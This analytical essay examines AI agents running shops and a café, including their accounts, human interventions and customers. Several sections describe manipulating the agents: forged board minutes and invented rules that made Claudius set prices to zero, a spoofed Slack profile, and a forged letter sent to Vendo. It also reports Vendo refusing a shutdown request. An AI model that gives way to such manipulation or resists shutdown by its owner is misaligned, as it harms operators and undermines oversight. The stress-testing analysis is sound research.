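Under Seymour Cash, discounts fell by 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity had shifted to refunds and credits.

Whether the shop gave away more or less in total depends on amounts that Anthropic has not published. Let D, G, R and C be the revenue that the shop gave up each week through discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits before Seymour Cash took over. If the average value of each kind of concession stayed the same, the weekly total changed by:

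−0.8D − 0.5G + 2R + C

R is doubled because tripling an amount adds twice the original. Suppose that discounts had cost $100 a week and giveaways $40. Seymour Cash would then have saved $80 a week on discounts and $20 on giveaways. If refunds and store credits had each cost $34 a week before, refunds would have risen by $68 and store credits by $34, leaving the shop $2 a week worse off. If refunds had started out smaller, the shop would have come out ahead. Some refunds may also have been justified, for orders that arrived late or not at all, and a stricter manager would have paid those too.

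Store credit causes another problem because a shop issues it in one week and customers spend it in another. The Happy Hour agent told Andon Labs that the customer's $1,000 purchase was a major injection of cash and was keeping the shop from bankruptcy. If he had really paid in cash, the bank balance would have risen by $1,000 while the shop owed him $50,000 in goods, so anyone judging the business by its balance that week would have thought it was doing well.

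### Andon Market's accounts

Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), and Luna pays one worker $24 an hour and two others $22. Observer reported only two workers, both full-time, and said Luna estimated operating costs at roughly $14,300 a month and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000.

The rent comes to $250 a day. At a gross margin of 50%, where half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, the shop must sell $500 a day to pay the rent alone. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna gave a lower target for the store as a whole, a margin in the mid-30s. At 35%, paying the rent takes about $710 of sales a day. The shop made only 28% on a tungsten cube that cost $162 and sold for $225.

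Andon Market's advertised opening hours in the spring add up to 56 a week. Paying one person $22 an hour to staff the shop for all of those hours would cost about $5,300 a month before payroll taxes. The table shows the sales needed to cover different sets of costs, assuming a 30-day month.

| Costs to cover | Amount per month | Daily sales needed at a 35% margin | Daily sales needed at a 50% margin |
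|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only | $7,500 | $710 | $500 |
| Rent and one attendant | $12,800 | $1,220 | $860 |
| Luna's estimate of operating costs, if it excludes stock | $14,300 | $1,360 | $950 |

*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, reports that Luna put its break-even point at about $500 a day. At a 50% margin, that would pay the rent but leave nothing for the staff. It is unclear how Luna got this figure, but it may have divided its monthly costs of $14,300 by 30 days, which gives $477. That calculation works only if the $14,300 includes the cost of the goods, which seems unlikely. Rent and one attendant account for $12,800 of it, leaving $1,500, whereas the goods behind $6,000 of sales would cost $3,900 at a 35% margin. Either way, the shop was far from breaking even, since Luna's revenue estimate works out at $200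 to $267 a day.

Early reports of the shop's results used the same number to mean different things. The Star reported that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening on 10 April, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* said Luna had spent about $13,000 running it. Money spent on candles is not yet a loss, because the shop can still sell them. ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* quoted Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that Luna "is making a profit". He may have meant that the goods sold for more than they cost, in which case the shop could still have made a large loss after paying its rent.

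The Stockholm café shows the same difficulty. *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of an original budget of over $21,000. It had therefore spent roughly $22,000 in its first weeks. Much of that went on one-time set-up costs, so the fall in the balance is a poor guide to how much the café loses in a normal month.

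By September, about five months after Andon Market opened, the press reported that its balance was about $60,000, down from $100,000. Five months' rent is $37,500, nearly all of the $40,000 fall. But one attendant would have cost another $26,700, and Luna had also paid for painters and stock. Even if the shop sold $8,000 worth of goods a month at a 50% margin, it would have earned only $20,000 towards these costs, and the balance should have fallen by more than $44,000 before any spending on painters or unsold stock. Sales may have grown well beyond Luna's estimate in the spring, or the landlord may have allowed a rent-free period. Otherwise, Andon Labs probably paid some of the costs from another account.

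It is unclear whether the balance accounts for rent, wages or the cost of running the model. Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on goods has to cover rent, labour and operations, which suggests that the agent treats them as the shop's costs. But a visitor wrote on Hacker News that the shop displays its finances and was down $500 that day, "not including the daily rent and employee cost". Andon Labs legally employs the workers, and its staff arrange their pay if Luna cancels a shift. Andon Labs also provides all the computing, and Luna did not say whether the shop pays for it. According to bzh.life, Luna has also applied for a loan, which would raise the balance without adding to the shop's earnings.

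The shop used up about $40,000 in five months if its balance reflects every cost. If Andon Labs paid the rent and wages separately, the total is about $104,000, plus the cost of the model. Some of that money bought stock that is still unsold.

Rent over the three-year lease comes to $270,000, so the $100,000 in starting capital could not keep the shop open for the full term without substantial profits. The founders did not expect such profits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). An independent shopkeeper with the same figures would be thinking about closing. Andon Labs can carry on because its main business is testing models for AI developers, and it learns something from the shop whether or not the goods sell.

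Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, its AI agent, Luna, argued in a post titled *On Running a Real Business* that the shop differs from a simulation because it has a real lease, real employees and real consequences. The lease and the employees are real, but the financial consequences fall on Andon Labs, which guarantees the workers' pay.

### Whether small stakes make the trials worthless

A sceptic might dismiss the trials if nobody could lose much. Economists have long had this argument about laboratory experiments, in which volunteers often play for a few dollars. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. Most often, higher pay made no difference to average performance, though it usually made the results less scattered. It did improve performance on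 tasks where more effort produces a better answer, and it tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks. They knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated people's departures from rational choice.

Small stakes therefore matter most when the result depends on how hard people try or how generous they feel. Raising the stakes will not correct mistakes people make because they don't know any better.

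Levitt and List (2007) are more doubtful about small stakes where moral behaviour is concerned. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, they describe a person who weighs money against doing the right thing. A larger sum is more tempting to take, but taking it also does more harm to whoever loses it. Tricking an AI-run office shop into giving away a $3 drink hurts nobody in particular, whereas emptying a family's shop would trouble most people. Many of the customers who tricked Claudius would presumably have left a struggling shopkeeper alone. But a business with a large bank account attracts professional thieves. Low stakes probably produced more pranks and fewer serious frauds than an ordinary shop would see, and the trials can't show which difference matters more.

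Both papers are about people, and an AI agent has no savings to lose. A larger sum can affect it only through the text it reads, or through operators who watch it more closely because more is at risk. Researchers could cheaply test the effect of the text by running the same agent in the same simulated shop and telling it that it had either $1,000 or $100,000. Andon Market offers a rough comparison, because Luna started with a hundred times as much as the newsroom's Claudius. The bigger budget clearly did not end careless buying. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. The model, the tools and the business also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the money.

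Some errors do not depend on how much money an agent controls. An agent that pays $100 for a metal cube and sells it for $80 loses $20, whether it has a thousand dollars in the bank or a million. Claudius made this mistake in phase one because it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Selling $50 of credit for $1 is also a bad bargain for a company of any size. Andon Labs found that agents did better when staff or well-meaning customers reminded them of their profit goal and asked whether a plan was feasible. These errors may therefore depend more on what an agent has recently read than on the sum it controls.

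The size of the eventual loss also depends on a business's checks, which usually increase with the size of the transaction. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, people copied the Slack profile of one of the company's employees and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a laptop, because a person still had to complete the purchase. The incident is good evidence that the agent would agree to sell at a large loss, but not that a company using it would have paid for the laptops.

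## Decisions made or prompted by people

The agent that agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 would look careful if judged only by its losses, but the human check on purchases had protected it. People helped to run all of these shops, so the results show what an agent can do only if readers also know what the people did.

### Labour, approval, rescue and prompting

Physical labour is the most visible kind of help, but it weakens a claim of autonomy the least, because human managers often have other people stock the shelves too. If any worker following the agent's instructions would have produced the same result, the agent deserves the credit or the blame. This no longer holds once workers choose which instructions to follow.

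Routine approval means a person must agree before the agent can take certain actions, such as placing an order. Its effect depends on what the person refuses. Suppose an agent proposes 200 purchases. Its supervisor approves 196, which earn $5 each, and refuses four that would have lost $300 each. The shop makes $980. Without the supervisor, it would have lost $220, even though the supervisor approved 98% of the purchases. Claudius needed approval for its purchases, but Anthropic's report on phase two does not give the number of refusals, so readers can't tell whether the check was a formality.

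In a rescue, somebody steps in to limit the harm from a mistake the agent has made or is about to make. Each rescue makes the shop's results look better than the agent's own decisions would have. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes human oversight of Claudius as limited, but reports that people reviewed its purchase requests, stepped in when it got stuck and did the physical work.

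Prompting towards a decision is harder to spot, because the agent announces the decision itself. A person might tell it to look into a problem, or hint at the answer they want. This most undermines claims that the agent has good judgement, since the judgement may have been the person's.

### Onions and a mistaken chief executive

In phase two of Project Vend, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions from a supplier, then settle any difference in price with the shop. If onions had risen to $0.80, the top of the range Seymour Cash had found, the shop would have owed the customer $60. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Seymour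 Cash cancelled the plan.

Reviewing purchases might not have stopped this contract, because the shop was never going to buy any onions. The agents dropped the plan once they heard about an obscure law that a colleague happened to know. Few human shopkeepers would have known that law either, and taking legal advice doesn't mean that someone else is running the shop.

The other incident is stronger evidence against the agent. Anthropic's staff were voting on a name for the AI chief executive, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without offering any evidence, that an entire section of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash, which they had already chosen for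 the role.

Claudius could have avoided this mistake without specialist knowledge, just by distinguishing a vote on a name from a vote on a job. If nobody had intervened, a customer might have ended up setting the shop's discount policy. Anthropic gives both incidents as examples and doesn't report a total, so outsiders can't work out how often the shop needed human intervention.

### Luna's work and the founders' work

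According to Fortune (2026), Petersson says Andon Labs' own businesses have zero human "decision-makers", although people do the physical work. The magazine reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

Luna did much the same in San Francisco. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each and rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It also registered the shop for rubbish collection and arranged a security system. According to bzh.life, it found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. The clerk Felix Carson, whom SFist calls Felix Johnson, asked in his interview whether he would speak to a human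 during the hiring process, and Luna said no.

People also helped set up the business. Petersson said the founders had "helped her a bit" by signing the lease and dealing with legal matters such as permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. The rent makes up just over half of the monthly operating costs that Luna estimated in the spring, so the founders' commitment accounts for part of the shop's losses, and human involvement can make an agent's results look worse as well as better.

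Andon Labs also employs the shop's staff and handles personnel matters. Luna at first scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, and the plan changed after a discussion with the company's team. According to News Anyway, an Andon Labs employee named Leah Stamm was Luna's main human contact. Software continuously checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. Company staff can then step in through Slack.

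Carson's account suggests that his job combines physical labour with some management. He told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna keeps track of deliveries and writes to suppliers. But Carson sometimes doesn't go to the back of the shop when Luna tells him to, because that would leave nobody watching the sales floor. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it.

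A worker who followed every instruction would have left customers alone in the shop and tried to pull up the cover. Carson's judgement therefore improves the shop's results, but nobody records it as an intervention. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off. He is only one clerk, though, and can't see most of what Luna does with suppliers and accounts.

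### How Luna came to dismiss an employee

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) broke the news of the dismissal in Time on 14 August 2026. Andon Labs published its own post, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", the same day. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes many of the messages from that post. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Once, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet at that hour. The employee clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late.

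Under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. But by then Luna had lost track of the handbook. Luna had also excused each late arrival as it happened, so the employee could have argued that none counted.

The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) gives the fullest English summary of the logs that Time saw and reproduces Andon Labs' announcement on X. This article and the messages in Mint are enough to reconstruct the main steps.

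| What Andon Labs' staff did | What Luna did next |
|---|---|
| Asked whether the shop had basic rules for employees | Wrote a full handbook |
| Did not prompt Luna about the lateness at first | Excused each late arrival and gave no warning |
| Told Luna to search its memory for the handbook | Found it and proposed a documented verbal warning |
| Told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and asked whether this was "really the right fit" | Recommended dismissal |
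| Reviewed the recommendation and let it stand | Told the employee and the other staff, according to Barmann |

Staff prompted every step towards the dismissal, including the writing of the rules the employee broke. Petersson admitted to Time that the message about the right fit was "a leading question" and signalled the outcome he wanted. Even when Luna proposed a verbal warning, it offered to go further if the staff saw a reason to.

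Luna may have changed its mind because of new information, not only because of the staff's hint. It had said it stopped at a warning because there was "no prior formal step on file", and the staff then told it that there had been such steps. The handbook allowed dismissal for lateness after a warning, so a manager applying the rules to the new information might well have made the same change without any hint.

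The new information and the leading question arrived together, and either could have produced the recommendation. Andon Labs could separate their effects by replaying the conversation with the information alone, the question alone, both, and neither. If Luna recommended dismissal as often with the information alone as with both, the question probably made little difference. If the question alone was enough to produce the recommendation, Luna was following its managers. Each version would need many runs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

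According to News Anyway, Andon Labs replayed the scenario on seven leading models and announced that most would have done the same as Luna. This is some evidence that the recommendation was not a quirk of one model. But if each model received the same leading question, their agreement is weak evidence of what any of them would have decided unprompted. Models trained to be helpful may readily agree with a manager, as Claudius did with customers who wanted discounts.

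In July, which News Anyway places after the dismissal, an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, running on the newer Claude Fable 5, recorded "no issue". This is only one case, and the model and circumstances had changed, but it suggests that Luna had not become a stricter manager. Luna was also lenient in choosing a replacement. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

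Sources disagree on some details. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which seems to conflict with Luna's statement that it had no formal step on file. Stan also names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Andon Labs says it was Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier conversations took place offline, so a person presumably held them. If so, people had done some of the disciplining, and Luna had to rely on their account of it. The employee's own account is missing. *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile, reports that the worker did not reply to Time, which withheld the person's identity by agreement with Andon Labs.

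### An AI "fires" a human

Andon Labs announced on X that, for the first time that it knew of, "an AI boss has fired a human employee". Time's headline said Claude had fired a worker, and The Star ran an article on the firing by the business magazine Inc. under the title *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Stan's headline, unusually, mentioned that someone had to remind the AI of its own rules.

Luna saw the late arrivals but did not treat them as a problem until a person raised the matter. It recommended dismissal after a person had steered it towards doing so. Only Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could end the contract. A more accurate headline would have been "AI recommends dismissal after its managers suggest it".

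Most of the articles did explain the prompting further down. Andon Labs also acknowledged it, writing in its post that this was "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". It added that the event had changed its view of AI, because it had not been sure that current models would make such a decision. That lesson is reasonable if the decision is understood as a recommendation made under guidance.

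Shorter versions of the story more easily leave out the fact that people prompted the decision. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) records the first known case of an AI manager dismissing staff and does not mention the people who prompted it. A researcher using such entries to count how often AI systems dismiss workers would count this one as a decision by an AI.

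### In defence of the human help

Andon Labs has a good reason for keeping people involved in personnel decisions. It guarantees the workers' pay and legal protection so that, in its words, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Letting an experimental agent dismiss people without review would be a cleaner test of its autonomy, but it would put employees at risk. The review therefore protects staff, though it limits what the dismissal can show about the agent's autonomy.

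Human managers also get help. In a large chain, the personnel department may remind a shop manager of the attendance policy, and a regional director may ask pointedly whether an employee is working out. People would still say the shop manager fired the employee. On this view, the critics hold Luna to a standard of independence that few human managers meet.

The comparison with a human manager is fair, but it depends on how much prompting each needs. Petersson thinks a human would have acted much sooner. Luna required "regular steering" from an Andon Labs staff member, according to the logs summarised in Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. A chain would soon worry about a human manager who, like Luna, mislaid the handbook and excused 17 late arrivals. The shops provide no figures for human managers, so we can't tell how much more help Luna needed.

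Luna had defended itself in April in a post published by Andon Market. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders, rotas and the like, most of them without human input. It said that in one week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to the staff schedule, and that "No human approved those decisions first". When a checkout tool broke, Luna went to the people it calls the Board. The SFGate reporter who visited in September concluded instead that people still had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made.

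Luna's examples are specific enough to be plausible, and they fit the reports of its dealings with painters and job applicants. But Luna forgot its own handbook, so its account is not reliable evidence of how often people helped it. Luna also argues in the post that what matters is whether it owns the outcomes, not whether it is completely autonomous. That is a different question. A football manager takes responsibility for a defeat without having kicked the ball, so owning an outcome does not show who made the decisions that led to it.

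### What an intervention log would have to record

Luna was replying to a Hacker News user who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, but the reply gave examples instead. Andon Labs later let Time see logs from the shop and quoted some of Luna's messages in its own post. For one decision, these disclosures partly show what came from people and what came from the AI, and outsiders know about the leading question because of them.

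The company should have records that give a fuller account of which decisions people made or prompted. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes a post in which the founders wrote that they were monitoring every interaction and measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. The company promotes organisations without humans in the loop, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

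A useful log would start with what the agent planned to do before anyone intervened. For the dismissal, the agent at first planned to do nothing, and later to give a verbal warning. The log would then record the exact words of the person who intervened, with new facts separated from suggestions, followed by the agent's revised plan and the name of whoever carried it out. It would also need to include conversations away from the computer and instructions that a clerk chose to ignore. An engineer's rewrite of the agent's prompt needs its own entry because it can affect every later decision.

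The log would also need to cover the occasions when people changed nothing. It should include approved purchases as well as refused ones, and count the decisions that nobody reviewed. Without these totals, readers can't calculate how often people intervened. The rate alone could still mislead them. If Luna makes 36 decisions a day, or about 1,080 a month, five interventions would affect fewer than 0.5% of them. Luna would seem almost fully autonomous even if the five included a dismissal and the largest purchase of the month. Each entry should therefore state how much money was involved and who could have been harmed.

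Someone outside the company should check a sample of the entries against the original messages, because staff may not count their own hints as interventions. Petersson told Business Insider that Andon Labs would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that this had not been necessary because the firing was warranted. Staff using that definition would log no intervention in the dismissal.

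## Employees, journalists and curious visitors as customers

In the office shops, any customer with a Slack account could, like the managers, get the agent to change a decision, and some spent hours trying. These customers worked for the developer or the host and knew that the shop was an experiment. Andon Market and the Stockholm café serve the public, but some people come to see the AI.

### How the customers differed from ordinary shoppers

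Customers of the AI-run shops differed from ordinary convenience-store shoppers in what they knew, what they wanted, how much time they had and how easily they could reach the person or agent setting prices. An ordinary shopper has a few minutes to spare, doesn't know who set the price and can't argue with whoever did, so she either pays it or leaves.

| Customers | What they knew | What they wanted | Time and access | Likely effect on the results |
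|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | That the shop was an experiment, and often how such models work | Snacks, odd goods, fun, finding flaws | Months, by Slack | More giveaways and losses than usual, but also free business advice |
| Wall Street Journal staff | That Anthropic wanted the agent tested | Free goods, fun, a good story | Three weeks, by Slack | Far more deception than usual |
| Fortune staff | That they were testing an agent | Items for a conference, and to break the agent | The run-up to the summit, with dozens of requests at once | More forbidden requests and a heavier load than usual |
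| Visitors to Andon Market | Often that an AI ran it | Gifts, or a look at the AI | Minutes, by telephone at the counter | Higher early sales, and little test of resistance to tricks |
| Café customers | Some knew, some did not | Coffee, or a look at the AI | Minutes, with an optional telephone | Much the same as at Andon Market |

Hostile customers lower a shop's profit and curious ones raise its sales, so calling the trials too hard or too easy in general makes little sense. Knowing about the experiment can also make customers forgiving. Someone who has come to see an AI run a café may be amused by an empty cake stand that would send an ordinary customer elsewhere.

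### Anthropic's staff and the metal cubes

Claudius resisted some attempts by Anthropic's employees to make it misbehave. Anthropic reports that the agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much worse at refusing requests that would harm only the shop.

As a joke, one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and colleagues then ordered cubes too. Claudius turned the requests into a product line it called "specialty metal items". Its costliest mistake was selling the cubes for less than it had paid.

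Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which other people then used to lower prices the agent had already quoted them. Some employees paid nothing for goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, according to one employee. A shop that takes a quarter off nearly every sale must mark its goods up by a third to recover what it paid for them. A drink that cost the shop $2.40 and was priced at $3.00 would sell for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents.

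Claudius gave in on discounts only under pressure from customers, though not necessarily because they deceived it. Many of its other errors required neither pressure nor deceit. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up, which would have lost money even with honest customers. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It also failed to take up the $100 offer for a $15 six-pack of Irn-Bru, missing a gain of about $85.

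The size of the loss on tungsten cubes was partly due to the customers, because a street shop would be unlikely to face a sudden craze for them. But the customers had only asked for an unusual product, and a shop that quotes prices before checking costs can lose money on ordinary products too.

Insider customers also gave Claudius useful advice. An employee suggested that it take pre-orders for special items, and the agent announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Others pointed out that its staff discount made no sense and that few people would pay for a Coke Zero next to a fridge of free ones. An owner would normally have to hire somebody for advice like this. Claudius mostly failed to profit from it, but a better agent with the same customers could have.

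By phase two, the agent's results depended strongly on who the customer was. Anthropic found that Claudius had become much better at serving customers who acted in good faith. It reliably found goods, set prices that left a margin and completed sales, but adversarial employees could still take advantage of it. Some tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price, which would have let them resell the gold at once for a profit. Others persuaded the agent to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off. This cost the shop no money, but it shows that one customer could change how Claudius dealt with all the others.

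Anthropic published one profit figure that combines good-faith orders with the staff's adversarial ones. Readers can sort the errors by kind, but they can't tell how much of the early losses came from each kind.

### Three weeks in the Wall Street Journal newsroom

Anthropic wanted the newspaper's staff to test the set-ups from both phases in an adversarial environment outside Anthropic's control. When the journalists tried to ruin the business, they were doing what Anthropic had hoped they would.

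According to To Vima's reprint of Joanna Stern's article, the first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was the only agent in the newsroom for about a week. At first, only a handful of Stern's colleagues could write to it, and it followed the rules strictly. The newspaper then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists, and the agent's resistance weakened as they kept negotiating.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius over several hours. She gradually persuaded it to accept a fictional history of itself in which profit had no place, and it announced a free-for-all, intended to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented. He said it had to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

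Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchases that left it with a loss of more than $1,000, including a PlayStation 5 that somebody had presented as a marketing expense. It offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear. It also made errors without being manipulated. One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left for her.

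The second version combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long then came back with forged company documents. One purported to show that the business existed partly for the enjoyment of the newspaper's staff. Another, made to look like board minutes, suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, who resisted at first but gave in after the two discussed it, and everything became free for the second time.

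Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have strayed from its instructions because its context window had filled up. As instructions and conversations accumulate, a model can lose track of its goals. If that is right, the amount of conversation may matter more than its hostility, and an agent serving 70 chatty but honest customers might also drift from its instructions, only more slowly. Claudius's strict behaviour with a handful of users fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the most determined tricksters had not yet arrived. Engineers could test between these explanations by filling one agent's context with harmless orders and another's with an equal amount of argument, then making the same dishonest request to both.

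### Whether the office result carried over

The phase-two shop in Anthropic's offices had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. The newsroom got the same kind of set-up, with the newer model and the AI chief executive, and made it fail within two weeks. This is the closest the series comes to a test of external validity. The agents' success with Anthropic's staff did not carry over to a large group of new customers who were determined to beat them.

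That refutes any claim that the phase-two agents could keep a shop solvent whoever its customers were. It is much weaker evidence about how they would do in an accountancy firm or a hospital waiting room, because investigative reporters are practised at finding the weak point in an organisation.

Differences in human help may also explain part of the gap between the office and newsroom results. Engineers had months to watch the office agents fail and repair them, but only weeks with the newsroom's agents. When Claudius mistakenly declared an Anthropic employee to be chief executive, the project's overseers took back control. Stern describes no similar intervention after the forged board meeting. In a real company, a supervisor who noticed that the shop had stopped charging would presumably have restored the prices the same day.

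The newsroom's two versions are hard to compare because the customers had learned from the first. By the time Seymour Cash took over, Long had spent hours finding out what kind of argument worked. The fraud that fooled the second version was also more elaborate than the one that fooled the first. That may mean the second version was harder to deceive, or Long may have prepared more thoroughly than she needed to. To find out, Anthropic would have had to give each version to journalists who had never used the other.

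A cleaner test of the customers' effect would use two identical machines in one building, with staff randomly assigned to each. One group would be told to shop normally, and the other would be invited to attack its machine. The groups would need separate Slack channels, because a discount code leaked from one to the other would spoil the comparison.

### Fortune's trial and the forged letter

Fortune's 25 or so editors and reporters also immediately tried to break their agent, Vendo. Lichtenberg reports that it refused to buy firearms, edible insects and marijuana, although marijuana is legal in Arizona. It also rejected a forged letter that an editor had Claude write on the hotel's letterhead. The letter named senior Fortune staff and included an instruction to treat the request as official.

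A staff member also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. A shop should not close because a customer says so, but its owner must be able to close it, so whether the refusal was right depends on who was asking. Because the request came from a staff member during a stress test, the refusal doesn't show whether Vendo thought it was dealing with a customer or the owner.

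Vendo's worst failures, the lost orders and the last-minute rush, happened because dozens of requests arrived together, without any deception. The testers loaded the agent more heavily than a quiet shop would, but a busy lunch hour also brings many orders at once. This weakness is therefore more relevant to ordinary trade than deception by a forged letter.

The trials in the two newsrooms don't show that agents learned to spot forgeries between November 2025 and June 2026. Claudius was selling goods at prices it could change, so journalists at the Wall Street Journal could try to talk it into lowering them. Fortune's staff had no such opportunity because Vendo was buying supplies for a conference. Fortune also doesn't name the model Vendo used. Developers train models to refuse requests for things like guns and drugs, but not requests for a free bag of crisps.

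The number of attempts matters even more. Lichtenberg describes one forged letter, while Long's first success came after more than 140 messages. Suppose half of those were hers and each had a 2% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 70 attempts works is 1 − 0.98^70, or about 76%. The same agent would reject a single attempt 98% of the time. Messages in a long conversation build on one another, so the true figures would differ, but an agent that rejected one forgery could still have been fooled if the forger had kept trying.

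### Early trade at the Stockholm café

The café's customers were mostly polite, which makes its mistakes easier to interpret. Mona took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day and described them as curious visitors.

Two unusual deals account for more than a quarter of that money, if the total includes both. A customer who wanted to treat other people paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees, which the café then had to supply. A startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months, presumably to get a share of the attention that the AI attracted.

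Without the two deals, the café took in about $240 a day. With 50 to 80 customers a day, that is $3 to $5 each, roughly the price of one drink. The revenue and customer estimates are therefore consistent with each other, and with a café where many people came in for a coffee and few had lunch.

Willison quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it proposed a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run Entirely by AI* (The Tico Times, 2026) reports that barista Kajetan Grzelczak showed reporters the shelf, which he called the "wall of shame", and pointed out 10 litres of olive oil and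 6,000 napkins.

Mona also made ordering mistakes that no customer had prompted. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, and it placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery. On days when it missed the bakery's deadline, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited context window, because the agent forgets that it placed old orders once they drop out of it. These errors are better evidence about ordinary business than anything that happened in the newsroom, because every café has to order supplies.

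It is less clear how much the café's customers knew. Daily Sabah reports that many found it amusing to visit a business run by an AI. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that most people ordered, sat down and left without knowing that the manager was not human. Both accounts could be true of different people on different days. But the café had a large screen showing its revenue and a shelf of absurd purchases, so customers who stayed to finish a cup would have had some chance to notice. Asking every tenth customer at the till would have settled the question with little effort.

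### Novelty demand and how to detect it

Novelty demand comes from customers who buy because an AI runs the shop, rather than for what it sells. Their purchases add real revenue but are poor evidence that the agent chooses stock or sets prices well, and they tend to come early in a trial.

A made-up example shows how much curious visitors can inflate a forecast based on early trade. Suppose an AI-run café serves 60 people a day in its first month. Fifteen of them want coffee and will keep coming at the same rate, and 45 want to see the AI. If the number of sightseers halves every month, the café will be serving about 16 people a day by the sixth month. Multiplying the first month's customers by twelve would overestimate the year's total by a factor of about 2.7.

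Mona treats the novelty of an AI-run café as part of the business. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a columnist asked Mona, through a barista, what it wanted for the café. Mona described a warm neighbourhood place that people visit for the novelty but that still feels human. In its April post for Andon Market, Luna wrote that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, but that novelty "brings people in once" and would not sustain a three-year lease.

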